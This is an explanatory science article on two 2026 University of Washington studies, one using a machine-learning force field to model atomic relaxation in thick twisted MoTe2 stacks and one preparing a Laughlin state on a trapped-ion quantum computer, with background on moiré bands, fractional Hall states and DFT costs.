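# The 2026 University of Washington studies of quantum materials with AI and a quantum computer

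## What the two studies did and the physics they rest on

Quantum materials are solids whose useful properties come from the quantum behaviour of their electrons. The best-known kind are superconductors, which carry current without resistance. In stranger kinds, made of certain very thin layers, the electrons act together so closely that a disturbance among them carries a third of an electron's charge. Physicists can write down the equations for such solids but can seldom solve them, because every electron repels every other and the number of possible arrangements grows exponentially with the number of electrons. Much of the field's work is therefore finding approximations that a computer can handle.

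In June 2026 a group at the University of Washington in Seattle published two studies that apply newer computing tools to this problem. In one, the group trained a machine-learning model to predict how the atoms settle in thick, twisted stacks of molybdenum ditelluride (MoTe2), a crystal that peels into sheets three atoms thick. In the other, it used a commercial quantum computer to prepare a Laughlin state, the electron liquid in which those one-third charges arise.

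### The announcement and the papers

The University of Washington announced both studies on 9 June. Yueyao Fan, a doctoral student in materials science and engineering, led the MoTe2 study, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 2 June. Lingnan Shen, a doctoral student in physics, led the quantum-computer study, which *Nature Communications* published on 8 June. Ting Cao, an associate professor of materials science and engineering, is the senior author of both studies, and Di Xiao, who chairs the same department, is a co-author of both.

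The PNAS study has the same subject, lead author and senior authors as a November 2025 preprint, *Layerwise Stratification and Band Reordering in Twisted Multilayer MoTe2* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained their model on a stack of three layers and then applied it to stacks of up to ten. They found that the two layers that meet at the twist distort much more than the layers outside them, and that electrons in the two groups of layers hardly mix. The preprint's eight authors all work at the University of Washington, and Fan, Zhang and colleagues presented the work under the same title at the American Physical Society's 2026 meeting. The numbers quoted for the PNAS study come from the preprint, and the PNAS version may differ in title or detail.

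In the second paper, *Realization of fermionic Laughlin state on a quantum processor*, Shen, Lin and colleagues (2026) prepared a state of six electrons on sixteen qubits of a quantum computer built by IonQ. Two of the five authors, Mao Lin and Cedric Yen-Yu Lin, work for Amazon Braket, Amazon's cloud service for renting time on quantum computers. In the abstract of the preprint, Shen, Lin and colleagues (2025) cited the spacing of the electrons and how they gather at the edges as evidence for the Laughlin state. The published version adds a measurement of topological entanglement entropy, which tests more directly for the kind of order that makes a Laughlin state special.

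The announcement credits Amazon and the US Department of Energy with supporting the research, without a breakdown by study. Fan and colleagues thank the Department of Energy and several smaller funders in their preprint but do not mention Amazon, so Amazon's share presumably went to the quantum-computer work. *Realizing the fermionic Laughlin state on a trapped-ion quantum processor*, a plain-language account of that work by Shen, Lin and three colleagues, appeared on Amazon's quantum technologies blog and ends by inviting readers to run experiments on Braket, which Amazon sells. Amazon's commercial interest is relevant to the post's claim of coming "closer to practical, large-scale quantum advantage", but it is no reason to doubt the measurements.

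Each study used one of the two tools. Fan and colleagues ran their model on ordinary computers, including those of a Department of Energy supercomputing centre and the university's own Hyak cluster. Shen and colleagues used a quantum computer and no machine learning. They tuned the five adjustable numbers that control their circuit beforehand, on an ordinary computer, with a standard routine for finding the minimum of a function. Some coverage conflated the two studies' methods. In *La IA y la computación cuántica aceleran el diseño de nuevos materiales*, the Spanish science news service Agencia SINC reported that the team had shown what combining AI with quantum computers can do. The combination is still a plan. "The next step is to bring these tools together," Cao said in the university's announcement.

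The announcement and Quantum Zeitgeist's *Molybdenum Ditelluride Shares Quantum Effects in AI Simulations* also overstate the size of the stacks. The announcement describes "dozens of sheets" and the article "vast stacks", but the thickest stack in the preprint has ten layers.

Neither study made a new material. Fan and colleagues calculated the properties of stacks that they did not build, and Shen and colleagues used a row of trapped ions to reproduce a state that physicists have known in semiconductors since the early 1980s. The second paper shows that researchers can prepare and check a known state, but it contains no candidate material. The announcement describes the study as showing how quantum computers can drive a "self-improving design loop" by discovering materials for future quantum computers. Any such loop would first need the ability to prepare and check a known state.

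### Bands and moiré patterns

An electron in a single atom can have only certain energies. When many atoms join in a crystal, each of these energies spreads into a band, a range within which an electron's energy depends on its momentum. Gaps with no allowed energies separate the bands. A full band carries no ordinary current, because for every electron moving one way another moves the opposite way. A solid with only full and empty bands is therefore an insulator. An electrode placed close to the crystal can pull some electrons out of the highest full band, called the valence band. The vacancies, called holes, move like positive charges.

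In a wide band, where energy varies a lot with momentum, an electron can lower its energy by changing its momentum, and the repulsion between electrons is a correction. In a flat band, the energy is nearly the same at every momentum, so the repulsion determines how the electrons behave. The most interesting quantum phases tend to appear in flat bands, which can be made by twisting two sheets relative to each other.

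Lay one atomic sheet on an identical one with a small twist, and the spots where the atoms line up form a large regular pattern of their own, much as two window screens do. This is a moiré pattern. Its period is

L = a / (2 sin(θ/2)),

where a is the spacing of the original lattice and θ the twist angle. For small angles this is close to a/θ with θ in radians, so halving the twist doubles the period. MoTe2 has a lattice spacing of about 0.35 nanometres. A twist of 3.7 degrees gives a period of 5.4 nanometres, a twist of 2 degrees gives 10, and a twist of 1 degree gives 20.

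Electrons in the twisted sheets respond to this pattern as if it were a second crystal with much larger cells. The large cells split the original bands into many narrow ones, some very flat. They also let experimenters control how full the bands are. In plain MoTe2, adding one hole per cell would take nearly 10¹⁵ holes per square centimetre, far more than an ordinary electrode can supply. A moiré cell at 3.7 degrees covers the area of about 240 ordinary cells, so one hole per moiré cell is only 4 × 10¹² per square centimetre. Experimenters can reach that density, or any fraction of it, by adjusting a voltage.

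The same large cells make calculations difficult. Each ordinary cell of a MoTe2 layer contains three atoms, so one moiré cell of a bilayer at 3.7 degrees has roughly 1,400 atoms, and a ten-layer stack at 2 degrees has about 25,000. Density functional theory (DFT), the standard method for computing forces and electron energies from quantum mechanics, becomes slow well below these sizes because its computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms. The first study therefore uses a machine-learning force field, trained on DFT results for a small stack, to predict the forces in a large one.

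### From the Hall effect to the Laughlin state

When a current flows along a thin strip in a magnetic field at right angles to the strip, the field pushes the moving charges sideways, and a voltage builds up across the width. This is the Hall effect, and the ratio of the current to the sideways voltage is the Hall conductance. In an ordinary metal, the Hall conductance varies smoothly with the field. In 1980 Klaus von Klitzing found that in a very thin, very cold layer of electrons under a strong field, it changes in steps, with plateaus at whole-number multiples of e²/h, where e is the electron's charge and h is Planck's constant.

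The steps arise because a magnetic field bends the electrons into circular orbits and splits their continuous range of energies into separate, perfectly flat bands called Landau levels. Each level holds exactly one electron per flux quantum, the unit h/e of magnetic flux through the layer. The filling ν is the number of electrons divided by the number of flux quanta. At ν = 1 the lowest level is full, at ν = 2 the lowest two are, and in each case an energy gap separates the filled levels from the next.

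The whole number on each plateau has a geometric origin. Every electron state in a band has a quantum-mechanical phase, and following the state around a small loop of momenta shifts that phase slightly. The sum of these shifts over all the momenta in the band, divided by 2π, is always a whole number, called the Chern number, C. A full band contributes C × e²/h to the Hall conductance. Because C is a whole number, it cannot change gradually. It can change only if the gap to a neighbouring band closes, so impurities and small distortions do not change the conductance.

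A Landau level has a Chern number of one, but a band can have a nonzero Chern number without any applied field. Duncan Haldane showed this in 1988 with a model of electrons hopping on a honeycomb lattice. Reversing the direction of time flips the sign of the Chern number, so the contributions cancel in a non-magnetic material. If the electrons magnetize spontaneously, they no longer cancel, and the steps appear at zero field. Physicists call this the quantum anomalous Hall effect.

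All of this works for electrons that ignore one another. In 1982 Daniel Tsui, Horst Störmer and Arthur Gossard saw a plateau at one third of e²/h, where the lowest Landau level is only a third full. No gap between bands can explain it. Robert Laughlin supplied the explanation the next year by guessing the form of the electrons' joint wave function:

Ψ = ∏ (zᵢ − zⱼ)³ × exp(−Σ |zᵢ|² / 4ℓ²).

Here zᵢ = xᵢ + iyᵢ gives the position of electron i as a complex number, the product runs over all pairs, and ℓ is a length set by the magnetic field. The exponential only keeps the electrons from spreading out. The cube makes them avoid each other very effectively, because the probability of an arrangement is the squared magnitude of Ψ, which falls as the sixth power of the distance between two electrons as they approach. Because the exponent is odd, Ψ also changes sign when two electrons trade places,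 as quantum mechanics requires for all fermions, including electrons. An exponent of three gives each electron about three flux quanta, which is a filling of one third. On the finite cylinder that Shen and colleagues used, N electrons need 3N − 2 flux quanta. Six electrons therefore need sixteen, which is why the study used sixteen qubits.

The one-third charge follows from the Hall conductance. If one extra flux quantum, h/e, slowly threads through a point in the liquid, the changing flux drives a Hall current outward. The charge that leaves equals the Hall conductance times the flux: (1/3)(e²/h) × (h/e) = e/3. This leaves a deficit of e/3 that moves around like a particle.

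These particle-like excitations are anyons. All elementary particles are either bosons, whose wave function stays the same when two of them trade places, or fermions, whose wave function changes sign. These are the only options in three dimensions, because a double swap can always be deformed into no swap at all. In a flat layer, one particle cannot slip over the other, so other phases are possible. For the excitations of the one-third state, a swap multiplies the wave function by a phase of 60 degrees. In Physics World's *Fractional quantum Hall state appears in ultracold atoms*, the physicist Julian Léonard describes anyons as "a completely new type of particle", although they are found only inside such a liquid.

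Anyons occur in liquids with topological order, a pattern of entanglement that extends across the whole liquid. Parts of a quantum system are entangled when their joint state can't be described by listing the state of each part. Deep inside a Laughlin liquid, the electrons have the same density everywhere, and no measurement at a single spot reveals the order. The order does affect global properties. For example, on a doughnut-shaped surface, the liquid has three lowest-energy states that no local measurement can tell apart. Designers of quantum computers like this property because noise is mostly local, so it would be unlikely to damage information stored in these states. However, the Laughlin state's anyons are Abelian, meaning that swapping them only multiplies the wave function by a phase. The best-known schemes for computing by moving anyons around need non-Abelian anyons, for which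 a swap turns one state into a different one.

### Fractional states in twisted MoTe2

Until 2023, the fractional Hall effect had been observed only in a magnetic field. Theorists had expected for more than a decade that a flat band with a Chern number could replace a Landau level, and twisted MoTe2 looked promising. The electrons at the top of its valence band come in two kinds, which have opposite spins and occupy different regions ("valleys") of momentum, and their moiré bands have opposite Chern numbers. If the holes are all of one kind, the material becomes magnetic and a single Chern band is left to fill.

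Cai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Signatures of Fractional Quantum Anomalous Hall States in Twisted MoTe2 Bilayer*, found this in two sheets twisted by about 3.7 degrees. They cooled the sample to 1.6 kelvin and varied its filling (ν), the number of holes per moiré cell, written with a minus sign. By reflecting circularly polarized light off the sample, they found that it was magnetic with no applied magnetic field over a wide range of fillings. The magnetism was most robust at ν = −1, where it lasted up to about 14 kelvin, and at ν = −2/3, where it lasted up to 4.5 kelvin.

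Magnetism alone does not establish a Hall state, so the team also measured the Chern numbers. They used a relation known as the Streda formula:

C = (h/e) × ∂n/∂B.

If a state has a gap and a Hall conductance of C × e²/h, the carrier density n at which it occurs must shift in proportion to the magnetic field B, with a slope that gives C. For an insulator with no topology, the density does not shift. To find the density, Cai and colleagues measured the light the sample emits when excited by a laser, which dims and shifts towards the blue whenever the holes form an insulating state. For C = −1, one tesla shifts the density by only about 0.6 per cent of one hole per cell, but the slopes fitted C = −1 at ν = −1, C = −2/3 at ν = −2/3 and, more faintly, C = −3/5 at ν = −3/5. The lines for the two stronger states continued down to zero field. As a control, when the team added electrons instead of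 holes, the insulating states they saw did not shift. A strong electric field across the layers destroyed the −2/3 state and turned the −1 state into an ordinary insulator.

A band two thirds full of holes is one third full of electrons, so the −2/3 state is closely related to Laughlin's state, with electrons and holes swapped. Cai and colleagues supported this interpretation by numerically solving a small model. At that filling, the model had three lowest-energy states, the number expected for topological order on a doughnut-shaped surface.

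The evidence was optical, which is why the title uses the word "signatures". Electrical measurements soon followed. Park and colleagues reported the fractional Hall plateau in the same volume of *Nature*. In Shanghai, Xu, Sun and colleagues saw both integer and fractional states in their own samples (*Observation of integer and fractional quantum anomalous Hall effects*, 2023). The discovery is secure because several laboratories agree, and work on the material has moved on. *Optical signatures of -1/3 fractional quantum anomalous Hall state in twisted MoTe2* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a state at one-third filling. *Twist-angle evolution from valley-polarized fractional topological phases to valley-degenerate superconductivity* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows the bilayer from fractional states to superconductivity as the twist changes.

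The Washington group was involved in this from the start. Five of the eight people who wrote the later preprint on thick stacks (Cao, Xiao, Xiaowei Zhang, Chong Wang and Xiaoyu Liu) also co-wrote the paper by Cai and colleagues. Cao and Xiao co-wrote the paper by Park and colleagues as well.

One reason for the excitement is that electrons in a moiré band can sit closer together than those in a Landau level, so they repel each other more strongly. It would take a magnetic field of about 160 tesla, more than three times what the strongest steady magnets produce, to pack as many flux quanta into a layer as a 3.7-degree sample has moiré cells. But the samples are hard to make. Cai and colleagues found that the fractional states appeared only when a sample had a large area with an unusually even twist.

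### Qubits, gates and the link between the studies

Such difficulties are the usual argument for building the states inside a quantum computer, where the experimenter sets the interactions. A qubit is a quantum system with two states, 0 and 1, and it can be in any combination α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where |α|² and |β|² are the probabilities of reading 0 and 1. In IonQ's machines, each qubit is a single charged ytterbium atom. Each qubit represents one orbital that an electron can occupy, and it reads 1 if the orbital is occupied and 0 if it is empty.

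A program for such a machine is a sequence of gates. A single-qubit gate changes α and β for one qubit. A two-qubit gate acts on one qubit in a way that depends on the other. For instance, the controlled-NOT gate flips the second qubit only if the first is 1. If the first qubit is in an equal mixture of 0 and 1 and the second is at 0, the gate leaves the pair in an equal mixture of 00 and 11, which is an entangled state. Single-qubit gates cannot entangle qubits. Most of the errors arise in two-qubit gates, so their number is a fair measure of how demanding a circuit is. The circuit that Shen and colleagues ran has 369 of them.

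Describing n qubits in full takes 2ⁿ numbers, which is about 10¹⁵ for fifty qubits but 65,536 for sixteen. Six electrons can occupy sixteen orbitals in only 8,008 ways, and a laptop can solve a problem of that size completely by exact diagonalization. Shen and colleagues could therefore check every result against the right answer. They could also have calculated everything they learned about the six-electron Laughlin state on an ordinary computer, so the experiment's value depends on whether the method will work for larger systems.

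Shen and colleagues' circuit simulates electrons in an ideal Landau level, with an artificial short-range repulsion for which Laughlin's wave function is the exact solution. It does not model MoTe2, although they cite the 2023 MoTe2 experiments as examples of topological order in real solids. Fan and colleagues model the real material atom by atom and calculate its bands and their Chern numbers. Whether holes in those bands would form a fractional state depends on how they repel each other. Finding out would take a separate calculation with many interacting particles, which neither study carried out for the thick stacks.

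## Training a force field on three layers and using it on ten

The bands of a twisted stack depend on the exact positions of its atoms, so Fan and colleagues first had to find them. These positions differ from those a rigid twist would produce, because the energy varies across the moiré pattern. Where atoms of one layer lie directly above atoms of the same kind in the next, the bulky tellurium atoms push the layers apart and raise the energy. Where molybdenum lies above tellurium, the layers can sit closer together and the energy is lower. Each layer therefore rotates and stretches slightly from place to place, which enlarges the low-energy regions and shrinks the high-energy ones. Physicists call this adjustment relaxation.

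The movements are small, but they matter because the bands are narrow. *DPmoire* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports a bandwidth of just over 10 meV for a MoTe2 bilayer twisted by 3.89 degrees. One meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, the energy an electron gains in crossing one volt. An error of a few meV, which would hardly matter in an ordinary semiconductor, can change the order of the bands or their Chern numbers in a moiré material.

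### Why DFT cannot relax a thick stack

To relax a structure, a program calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom a short way along its force, and repeats until the forces are close to zero. This often takes a hundred steps or more. With DFT, the program must solve for all the electrons again at each step.

The computing time grows roughly as the cube of the number of atoms, N, because of the way DFT describes the electrons. It uses a set of orbitals whose number is proportional to N, and each orbital is a list of numbers whose length is also proportional to N. The program has to keep every orbital independent of every other, which means comparing about N² pairs, and each comparison takes about N operations.

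N follows from the moiré period. For the twist angles used here, one moiré cell contains (L/a)² = 1/(4 sin²(θ/2)) ordinary cells in each layer. At 6.01 degrees that is 91 cells per layer, so three layers with three atoms per cell have 91 × 3 × 3 = 819 atoms. At 1.41 degrees there are 1,657 cells per layer, so ten layers have 49,710 atoms. The last column of the table gives the computation required for one DFT step if the cubic rule holds.

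| Stack | Twist | Cells per layer | Atoms | Relative DFT cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1+2 | 6.01° | 91 | 819 | 1 |
| 2+2 | 6.01° | 91 | 1,092 | 2.4 |
| 1+2 | 4.41° | 169 | 1,521 | 6.4 |
| Ten layers | 6.01° | 91 | 2,730 | 37 |
| Ten layers | 1.41° | 1,657 | 49,710 | 224,000 |

If one step took an hour for the smallest stack, it would take about 25 years for the largest. The smaller twist multiplies the time by about 6,000, and the extra layers multiply it by 37.

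Even bilayers become too large for standard DFT at small twist angles. In *Transfer learning relaxation, electronic structure and continuum model for twisted bilayer MoTe2* (2024), Mao, Xu and colleagues used DFT down to 2.88 degrees, where a bilayer has 2,382 atoms per moiré cell. They used machine learning to relax structures at smaller angles, down to 1.1 degrees.

### How a machine-learning force field works

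A force field is a formula that gives the forces on atoms from their positions alone, without solving for the electrons. Traditional force fields have a fixed form with a few adjustable parameters. A machine-learning force field replaces the fixed form with a flexible function, usually a neural network, and fits it to DFT results. It typically writes the energy of the whole structure as a sum of contributions from single atoms:

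E = Σᵢ ε(Dᵢ).

Dᵢ is the descriptor of atom i, a list of numbers that records which atoms lie within a cutoff distance, along with their distances and angles. The cutoff is often around 6 ångströms (Å), or 0.6 nanometres. The descriptor must stay the same if the whole structure rotates or if two atoms of the same element trade places, since neither changes the energy. The network ε turns the descriptor into an energy. Some newer networks learn their own descriptors and pass information between neighbouring atoms, so that atoms beyond the cutoff can also affect the result.

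The force on an atom is the rate at which the total energy falls as the atom moves, Fᵢ = −∂E/∂rᵢ, so the program can calculate it directly from the network. Training adjusts the network until its energies and forces match the DFT values as closely as possible. The forces supply most of the information, because a DFT calculation on 819 atoms gives one total energy but 2,457 force components.

An atom has about the same number of neighbours in a large structure as in a small one, so the computation a force field needs grows in proportion to the number of atoms. The ten-layer stack at 1.41 degrees therefore needs 61 times as much computation per step as the three-layer stack at 6.01 degrees. With DFT, it would need 224,000 times as much. A force field of this kind gives only positions, energies and forces, so researchers still have to solve for the electrons once, in the relaxed structure, to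 find the bands.

### A training stack with both kinds of interface

The force field is reliable only for atomic surroundings similar to those in its training data, so the choice of training structure matters more than its size. A thick stack with a single twist contains two kinds of interface. Seen from above, a layer of MoTe2 is a honeycomb with molybdenum at every other corner and pairs of tellurium atoms at the rest. Turning the layer by 180 degrees swaps the two sets of corners. Neighbouring layers can therefore point the same way (R-type stacking) or opposite ways (2H stacking, as in the natural crystal). In the stacks that Fan and colleagues studied, the moiré interface is R-type with a small twist, and all the other interfaces are 2H.

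A twisted bilayer has only a moiré interface, and an untwisted bilayer has only one kind of stacking. The smallest stack with both a moiré interface and a 2H interface is 1+2, a single layer twisted on top of a 2H pair. Its middle layer touches one interface on each side.

The training stack can have a fairly large twist because a moiré cell contains the same sideways shifts between layers whatever the angle. Around any one point, the twisted layers look almost like untwisted layers with one of these shifts, and the shift takes all its possible values across the cell. A smaller twist samples them more finely, with 1,657 points per layer at 1.41 degrees compared with 91 at 6.01 degrees.

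To fill the gaps, Fan and colleagues ran 5,500 steps of ab initio molecular dynamics at 500 kelvin, a simulation in which the forces are calculated with DFT and the atoms move according to Newton's laws. The heat makes bonds stretch and bend, and makes layers shift against each other, so the simulation produces many arrangements near the relaxed one. The researchers used 80 per cent of the snapshots for training.

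If every step counts as a snapshot, that is 4,400 snapshots and about 3.6 million atomic environments. They contain much less independent information than those numbers suggest. Liu and colleagues point out that structures close together in such a simulation are very similar, and call this a relatively inefficient way to build a training set. Fan and colleagues' method is simple, but it runs many computationally demanding DFT calculations on nearly identical structures.

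### Testing the forces and the coverage

Fan and colleagues compared the model's forces with DFT in two structures outside the training set. The error was below 0.03 eV/Å for a 1+2 stack at 4.41 degrees, a smaller twist than in the training stack, and below 0.04 eV/Å for a 2+2 stack at 6.01 degrees, which has an extra layer. The model therefore stays accurate after a modest change in angle or thickness.

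These errors are small for a force field but larger than those of some competing force fields. Liu and colleagues reported 0.007 eV/Å for tungsten diselenide (WSe2) and 0.014 eV/Å for molybdenum disulfide (MoS2), two closely related materials. The comparison is rough because the test structures differ, and hotter structures have larger forces and usually larger errors.

A small average error does not guarantee a correctly relaxed structure either. The Washington group itself warns of this in a later paper, *Distilling universal machine-learning potentials for moiré lattices across one million atoms* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), on which Fan is one of two equal first authors. The group tested ten "universal" force fields, which other groups had trained on a wide range of materials. The best had an average force error of 0.018 eV/Å, below the limits quoted for the thick-stack model, but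 it relaxed a MoTe2 bilayer wrongly. According to DFT, the gap between the layers should differ by 0.140 Å between two of the local stackings, but the model gave a difference of 0.084 Å. Another model, with an average force error of 0.021 eV/Å, gave 0.058 Å.

Layers slide over each other and bend very easily, so a small error in the forces that always favours one stacking over another can shift a whole region. Random errors largely cancel over many atoms. The universal models had seen few or no moiré structures in training, whereas Fan and colleagues trained their model on the right material in the right kind of stack. This makes a consistent error less likely in their model, though the average force error alone cannot rule it out.

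Fan and colleagues also checked whether the training data covered the surroundings that atoms have in other stacks. They used a method from information theory that Schwalbe-Koda and colleagues had developed for atomic data. For an atomic environment with descriptor Y, the method adds up its similarity to all the training environments Xᵢ and takes the negative logarithm:

δH(Y) = −ln Σᵢ exp(−|Y − Xᵢ|² / 2h²),

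where h sets how close two descriptors must be to count as similar. If Y matches a training environment exactly, the sum is at least one and δH is zero or negative. If nothing in the training set resembles Y, the sum is close to zero and δH is large. The environment counts as covered when δH is at most zero. In different comparisons, Fan and colleagues found coverage of over 80, over 95 and over 99 per cent.

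This test needs no DFT calculation on the new structure, so it works for stacks that DFT cannot handle. At the highest coverage, almost every atom has surroundings similar to those in the training data. At the lowest, up to one in five atoms does not, and the model has to extrapolate. The force tests suggest that it may still be accurate there, but coverage measures only similarity to the training data, not the error in the forces.

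### Whether three layers are enough for ten

Fan and colleagues did not compare the model's forces in a ten-layer stack with DFT. They justify using the model there by assuming that each layer is affected mainly by the layers next to it. If so, a thick stack contains only the kinds of interfaces the model was trained on.

There are good physical reasons to expect a force field trained on three layers to work on ten. The layers of MoTe2 are about 7 Å apart. The attraction between two thin sheets falls roughly as the fourth power of their distance, so a layer two places away pulls about one sixteenth as hard as the nearest one. Relaxation depends on how the energy changes when one layer slides sideways over another, and that change falls off much faster with distance because the effects of individual atoms average out.

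The tests include no layer with a 2H interface on both sides. In a 1+2 or 2+2 stack, every layer is either on the outside or touches the moiré interface, but a ten-layer stack with one twist has six or seven layers between two 2H interfaces. This is probably a minor gap, since most atoms in such a layer are close to only one neighbouring layer, and the training stack contains a 2H interface. Fan and colleagues could have checked with a 1+3 stack, which has such a layer and no more atoms than the 2+2 stack they tested. Even a single DFT calculation on ten layers at 6.01 degrees would, by the cubic rule, take less than one per cent of the computing time used for the training data, although it would need about eleven times the memory of one training step.

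Electric fields are a more serious concern because they reach further. *Polarization-driven band topology evolution in twisted MoTe2 and WSe2* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, showed that relaxation creates patches of positive and negative charge across the moiré pattern. Some of this charge comes from strain within the layers (piezoelectricity) and some from electrons shifting between layers (ferroelectricity). Zhang and colleagues stressed that the resulting long-range interactions change rapidly as the twist angle gets smaller.

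By a simple estimate that ignores screening by the layers, the field of a triangular charge pattern with period L fades over a distance of about 0.14 L. Two layers away, about 5 per cent of the field remains at 6.01 degrees and about half at 1.41 degrees. A model with a short cutoff cannot represent this effect. The coverage test cannot detect it either, because two atoms with the same close neighbours have the same descriptor regardless of what is further away.

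Lou, Lewis and Rossi (2026), in *Long-Range Machine Learning of Electron Density for Twisted Bilayer Moiré Materials*, found that ignoring such distant effects can cause large errors in predicted electronic bands. They trained models to predict electron density, then calculated the bands from it. For untwisted MoS2 bilayers, a model with a 6 Å cutoff predicted the density to within 0.09 per cent, but the resulting bands were off by 330 meV. A model with long-range descriptors reduced the band error to about 10 meV. In graphene, which has no comparable charge pattern, the short cutoff worked well.

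Force predictions seem to carry over to new structures better than band predictions. Lou and colleagues themselves used a machine-learning force field to relax twisted graphene. Huang and colleagues trained a model with a 6 Å cutoff on bilayers twisted by 7.34 and 5.09 degrees, and its force error was no larger at 3.48 degrees, an angle left out of the training set. If long-range fields mattered much for the forces, the error should have grown. That evidence covers only two layers and no angle as small as 1.41 degrees, so the relaxed positions are most reliable at moderate angles and least certain in thick stacks with very small twists.

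All these checks compare a model with DFT, which has errors of its own that a force field trained on it inherits. Common versions of DFT do not properly describe the weak van der Waals attraction that holds the layers together, so researchers add a correction, which reduces the error but does not eliminate it. Liu and colleagues note that the choice of correction can change the calculated distance between layers by a few tenths of an ångström, more than the 0.140 Å difference that the universal models failed to reproduce. For MoTe2, they found that an older correction called D2 best matched the measured lattice constants.

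The force field could in principle handle the "dozens of sheets" mentioned in the University of Washington announcement, since thirty layers at 6.01 degrees have 8,190 atoms, far fewer than ten layers at 1.41 degrees. It is unconfirmed whether the PNAS version, which has the same title as the preprint, goes beyond ten layers.

### Other machine-learning tools for moiré materials

Zhang and colleagues had already used machine-learned force fields to relax moiré bilayers in 2024. This let them reach small twist angles, and they found that the Chern numbers of the top bands change sign as the angle changes. Fan and colleagues extend that work from one interface to the many in a thick stack.

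Shaidu, Naik and colleagues (2025) also looked beyond bilayers. In *Transferable dispersion-aware machine learning interatomic potentials for multilayer transition metal dichalcogenide heterostructures*, they built a neural-network force field for stacks that combine different materials of the MoTe2 family. They trained it on small cells through active learning, in which the program picks the structures that would be most useful to add to the training set. According to a summary by Lawrence Berkeley National Lab (2025), the force field matches DFT for moiré structures of more than 1,000 atoms. For graphene, Wang, Clark and colleagues, in *An atomic cluster expansion potential for twisted multilayer graphene*, designed small training structures meant to capture every possible misalignment between layers.

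DPmoire, software by Liu and colleagues, uses no twisted structures in training. It takes untwisted bilayers only two cells wide and two cells long, shifts one layer sideways by various amounts, and holds one atom in each layer in place so that the layers cannot slide back to their preferred stacking. It then runs molecular dynamics with a simple force field that estimates its own error. The simulation uses the predicted forces unless the estimated error is large, in which case the program runs DFT and adds the result to the training data. This keeps out many of the nearly identical structures that an ordinary simulation produces. DPmoire then trains a more accurate neural network on the collected data and tests it on twisted structures.

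For bilayers twisted by 7.34 degrees, the atomic positions found by DPmoire differed from those found by DFT by at most 0.039 Å in WSe2 and 0.003 Å in MoS2, and the bands were nearly identical. Agreement was slightly worse for MoTe2 with both layers pointing the same way, the arrangement at the moiré interface in the Washington stacks. In the MoTe2 test, small errors in the distance between layers led to small differences in the bands. DPmoire takes much less computation to train than the 1+2 recipe, but Liu and colleagues demonstrated it only for bilayers.

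Other groups have used machine learning to model the electrons. In *Transfer learning electronic structure*, Bao, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the Hamiltonian, the table of numbers from which a program calculates the bands. They trained it on many untwisted MoTe2 structures, then refined it on 48 twisted ones. Before the refinement, the largest average errors in the Hamiltonian were about 3 meV and the predicted bands did not match DFT. Afterwards, these errors fell to about 0.5 meV and the Chern numbers agreed with DFT. The network takes 200 seconds for 1,000 atoms, and Bao and colleagues applied it to a ribbon of 253,140 atoms. Such a model could predict the Hamiltonian from the relaxed positions that a force field produces, but it would first need training on thick stacks.

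The Washington group next stopped training a new model for every material. Huang and colleagues argue that models built from scratch for one twisted system, including the thick-stack model, need too much DFT data to cover the many possible combinations of materials, angles and layers. They instead started with a universal force field, orb-v3, and trained it further on bilayers made from five related materials, including MoTe2. They used 710 DFT calculations for this training and another 395 for testing, compared with 5,500 DFT steps for the thick-stack model. To reduce computation, they ran the molecular dynamics with an existing universal model and used DFT only on selected snapshots.

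The extra training cut the average force error from 0.041 to 0.0075 eV/Å. It also corrected the relaxed structure, in which the universal models had underestimated the difference in layer spacing. That difference was now 0.144 Å, compared with 0.140 Å in DFT. Extra training on as few as eight moiré structures halved the force error.

The improved model still needed too much memory for very large structures, so Huang and colleagues used it to train a smaller one. In this technique, called distillation, the large model labels new structures with forces and the small model learns to reproduce them. The researchers added 21,833 such structures to the 710 with DFT labels. The small model has 2.3 million parameters, 9 per cent as many as the large one, and its force error is about 20 per cent higher. It saves memory by predicting the forces directly, without calculating an energy first. The forces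 may therefore not conserve energy exactly, but this matters little for finding where the atoms come to rest. The small model can handle a million atoms on one graphics processor, at under ten seconds per step. The large model runs out of memory at about 36,000 atoms, which is too few for ten layers at 1.41 degrees.

Huang and colleagues used the small model on three layers of MoTe2 with two opposite twists, of 4.15 and 3.89 degrees. The two moiré patterns have slightly different periods and together form a larger pattern 77 nanometres across. Each repeat of this pattern contains 439,473 atoms, about twelve times as many as the large model can handle on a single processor. After relaxation, the two moiré patterns lock together over wide areas, and narrow walls between these areas absorb the mismatch. At the walls, the spacing of one moiré pattern shrinks by 42 per cent and that of the other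 grows by 22 per cent, although each atom moves only slightly.

The new model has not replaced the older one for thick stacks. Its training set contains only bilayers, as do the published force tests. The three-layer structure has a twist at both interfaces, so it provides little evidence of how the model would perform on a long run of untwisted 2H layers. The 1+2 stack is still the more direct source of training data for that case.

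## How atoms and electrons behave in the simulated stacks

Fan and colleagues used their force field to relax stacks with one to five layers on each side of the twist. They then used DFT to calculate the electronic bands of the 2+2 stack, which has two layers twisted on top of two others. Its moiré cell has 4,764 atoms at a twist of 2.88 degrees and 7,572 at 2.28 degrees. To study the effect of an electric field, they used a continuum model, which replaces the atoms with a smooth repeating potential in each layer and a tunnelling strength between layers.

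| Result | Stacks | Method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positions of the atoms | 1+1 to 5+5 | Machine-learning force field |
| Bands, and the layers their electrons occupy | 2+2 | DFT on the relaxed positions |
| Bands and polarization in an electric field | 2+2 | Continuum model fitted to the DFT bands |

The results about thick stacks therefore concern mainly the atoms, and the detailed electronic predictions concern four layers.

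### Large shifts at the interface and small ones beyond it

Fan and colleagues measured relaxation by the average sideways displacement of the molybdenum atoms in each layer. In the 5+5 stack, the two layers that meet at the twist move the most. At twist angles between 2 and 5 degrees, the average displacement drops by about 0.1 Å from each interface layer to the next layer out, and by much less over the three layers after that. At 3.89 degrees, the interface layers move 4.5 times as far as the next layers out. Combined with the 0.1 Å drop, that ratio implies displacements of roughly 0.13 and 0.03 Å. At 0.96 degrees, the ratio is only 1.3.

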